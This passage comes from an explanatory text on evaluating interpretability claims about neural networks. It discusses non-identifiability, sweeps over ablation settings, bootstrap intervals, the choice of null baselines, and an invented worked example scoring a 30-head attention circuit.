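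They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They patched the network's internal states, made the matching change in the algorithm and checked whether the two responded the same way. Two different algorithms both got perfect scores, each at several places in the network. So richer interventions resolve the example with A and B but don't solve the problem in general.

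Non-identifiability, where many explanations fit equally well, would also make results sensitive to settings, because a small change to the search can return a different explanation. The paper recommends that researchers who face non-identifiability report all the explanations that fit.

Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm can accept this argument, since finding that algorithm requires evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them.

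### A sweep over the defensible settings

Random controls and untrained models are normally run under one choice of settings. A sweep varies the settings themselves:

1. List every setting that another analyst could reasonably have chosen differently.
2. Remove the options that the claim rules out.
3. Compute the score for every remaining combination. Changing one setting at a time would miss cases where two of them interact.
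4. Sort the scores, plot them, and mark which settings produced each one.

Psychologists call the full set of results a multiverse analysis, and the sorted plot a specification curve. Neuroscientists have directly measured the problem this method addresses. Research groups given the same brain data and the same question got different results.

A sweep shows whether a conclusion holds across the arbitrary choices, and which choice matters most. But if 20 of 24 combinations score above 60%, that doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that the true score is above 60%. Adding three nearly identical blur strengths to the list would change the proportion without adding any evidence.

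The analyst still chooses which options go on the list, as with the average ranks for attribution methods. The range will be too wide if the list includes an option that changes the question, and too narrow if it leaves out an awkward but reasonable one. Publishing the list with a reason for each exclusion lets readers judge those choices. A narrow range also won't reveal a flaw that every combination shares, such as leaving all the MLPs running.

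When comparing two circuits, the analyst should take the difference between their scores under each combination of settings. One circuit might score 52% to 97% across the combinations and another 48% to 93%. These ranges overlap almost entirely, but the first circuit could still score 4 points higher under every combination.

### Bootstrap intervals

To get a bootstrap interval for a faithfulness score, an analyst recomputes the score on several thousand resampled sets of prompts and takes the middle 95% of the results. If the score is a ratio of means, the analyst has to recompute both means for each resampled set.

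The interval covers only sampling noise. It assumes the prompts are independent, which is doubtful if they come from a few templates. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts gives a more realistic interval for a claim about new sentences, though it will be rough if there are only a few templates.

If the circuit came from a search, the analyst also has to decide whether to repeat the search on each resampled set. Repeating it measures the uncertainty of the whole procedure, including which edges it returns, while keeping the circuit fixed measures only the uncertainty of that circuit's score. The tentative stability threshold of 0.8 for the Jaccard index applies to circuits found by repeating the search.

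### Models with a known mechanism

Controls, sweeps and intervals can't establish that an explanation is correct. For that, researchers need a case where they already know the answer, such as a compiled model or artificial activations made from chosen features.

A method that fails on compiled models has a serious problem, provided the test defines the right answer under the same ablation as the method. Passing is weaker evidence that the method works on trained models, because compiled models are usually much tidier. For example, the compiled circuits passed the strict tests of Shi and colleagues, which showed that the tests don't reject a perfect circuit, but not how often they accept a flawed one.

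### Which null, and how large an effect

The choice of null is also an analysis setting, and it can change the result. Sentiment probes on BERT beat guessing but not a model with random weights. The docstring circuit passes the partial necessity test when compared with random circuits from the rest of the model, but fails when compared with random circuits from the whole model. A researcher who tried several nulls and reported only the most favorable one could make a score look more meaningful than it is, which the controls are supposed to prevent.

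Each null excludes a particular rival explanation, so the choice of null isn't arbitrary in the way that the choice of blur strength is. The right null depends on the claim, as does the zero point for SAE scores. The analyst can choose a null by naming the most plausible rival explanation, ideally before seeing the scores.

A score above the null may still mean very little. With enough prompts, an analyst can reliably distinguish a circuit that scores 43% from random circuits that score 41%, but nobody would call the 43% circuit a good explanation. Measuring the gap in standard deviations of the null doesn't solve this. In the geography test, the paper describes the trained layers' advantage as slight, but by the final layers it is about 25 standard deviations, presumably because the random models hardly differ from one another.

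How large a score needs to be depends on its use, so a null distribution can't determine the threshold. A circuit that recovers 60% of a logit difference may be enough to decide where to look next but far too little to predict how the model will behave after an edit.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher studies prompts like "The cup is red and the box is blue. The cup is". She claims that 30 attention heads account for most of the model's preference for the right colour over the wrong one.

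The full model's logit difference is 4.0. When she replaces every head's activation with its mean over a set of reference prompts, it falls to 0.5. With only the 30 heads intact, it is 3.44, so the score is (3.44 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 84%.

She then draws 200 random sets of 30 heads. The 95th percentile of their scores is 41%, and none reaches 84%, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. If 41% is treated as zero, the circuit's rescaled score is (84 − 41) / (100 − 41), or 73%.

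Next she lists the settings. Her claim rules out zeros, which would also remove the information that a colour comes next. It leaves four choices open:

- means or activations from single prompts (two options)
- the set of reference prompts (three options)
- keeping the heads at every token position or only where she described them (two options)
- a ratio of means or a median of ratios (two options)

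That makes 24 combinations, and the scores range from 52% to 97%. Most of the spread comes from the replacement value, with scores of 68% to 97% for means and 52% to 79% for single prompts. She also rescores the random circuits under each combination. The real circuit scores above their 95th percentile every time. Where its score is lowest, at 52%, their 95th percentile is 33%.

Finally, she resamples her 400 prompts 10,000 times. The 95% interval is 80% to 88% for the original settings and 46% to 58% for the lowest-scoring combination.

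| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Original score | 84% |
| Bootstrap interval, original settings | 80% to 88% |
| Random circuits, 95th percentile | 41% |
| All 24 combinations | 52% to 97% |
| Bootstrap interval, lowest-scoring combination | 46% to 58% |

A researcher might write: "With mean ablation over our main reference set, these 30 heads recover 84% of the logit difference (95% interval 80% to 88%). The 95th percentile for random sets of 30 heads is 41%. Across 24 combinations of settings, the score for our 30 heads ranges from 52% to 97%."

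She can also say that the circuit does better than random ones at all of these settings. Her claim that the heads account for "most" of the preference holds for the means she tried, but it isn't secure for single-prompt activations, where the lowest interval extends below half. She therefore has to name the replacement value when she makes the claim. If she reported only "84%, plus or minus 4", readers would see an interval 8 points wide and wouldn't learn that the score varies by 45 points across settings.

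She can't conclude from these results that the circuit explains 84% of how the model does the task, that no other set of heads would score as well, or that her circuit is better than someone else's that scored 79% under other settings.

If she found the heads by searching for a high score, random sets of heads are too weak a control. She would need to run the same search on a nonsense task, as Drori did with pruned circuits. If that search also found 30 heads scoring about 80%, her 84% would be poor evidence that the model uses these heads to recall colours.
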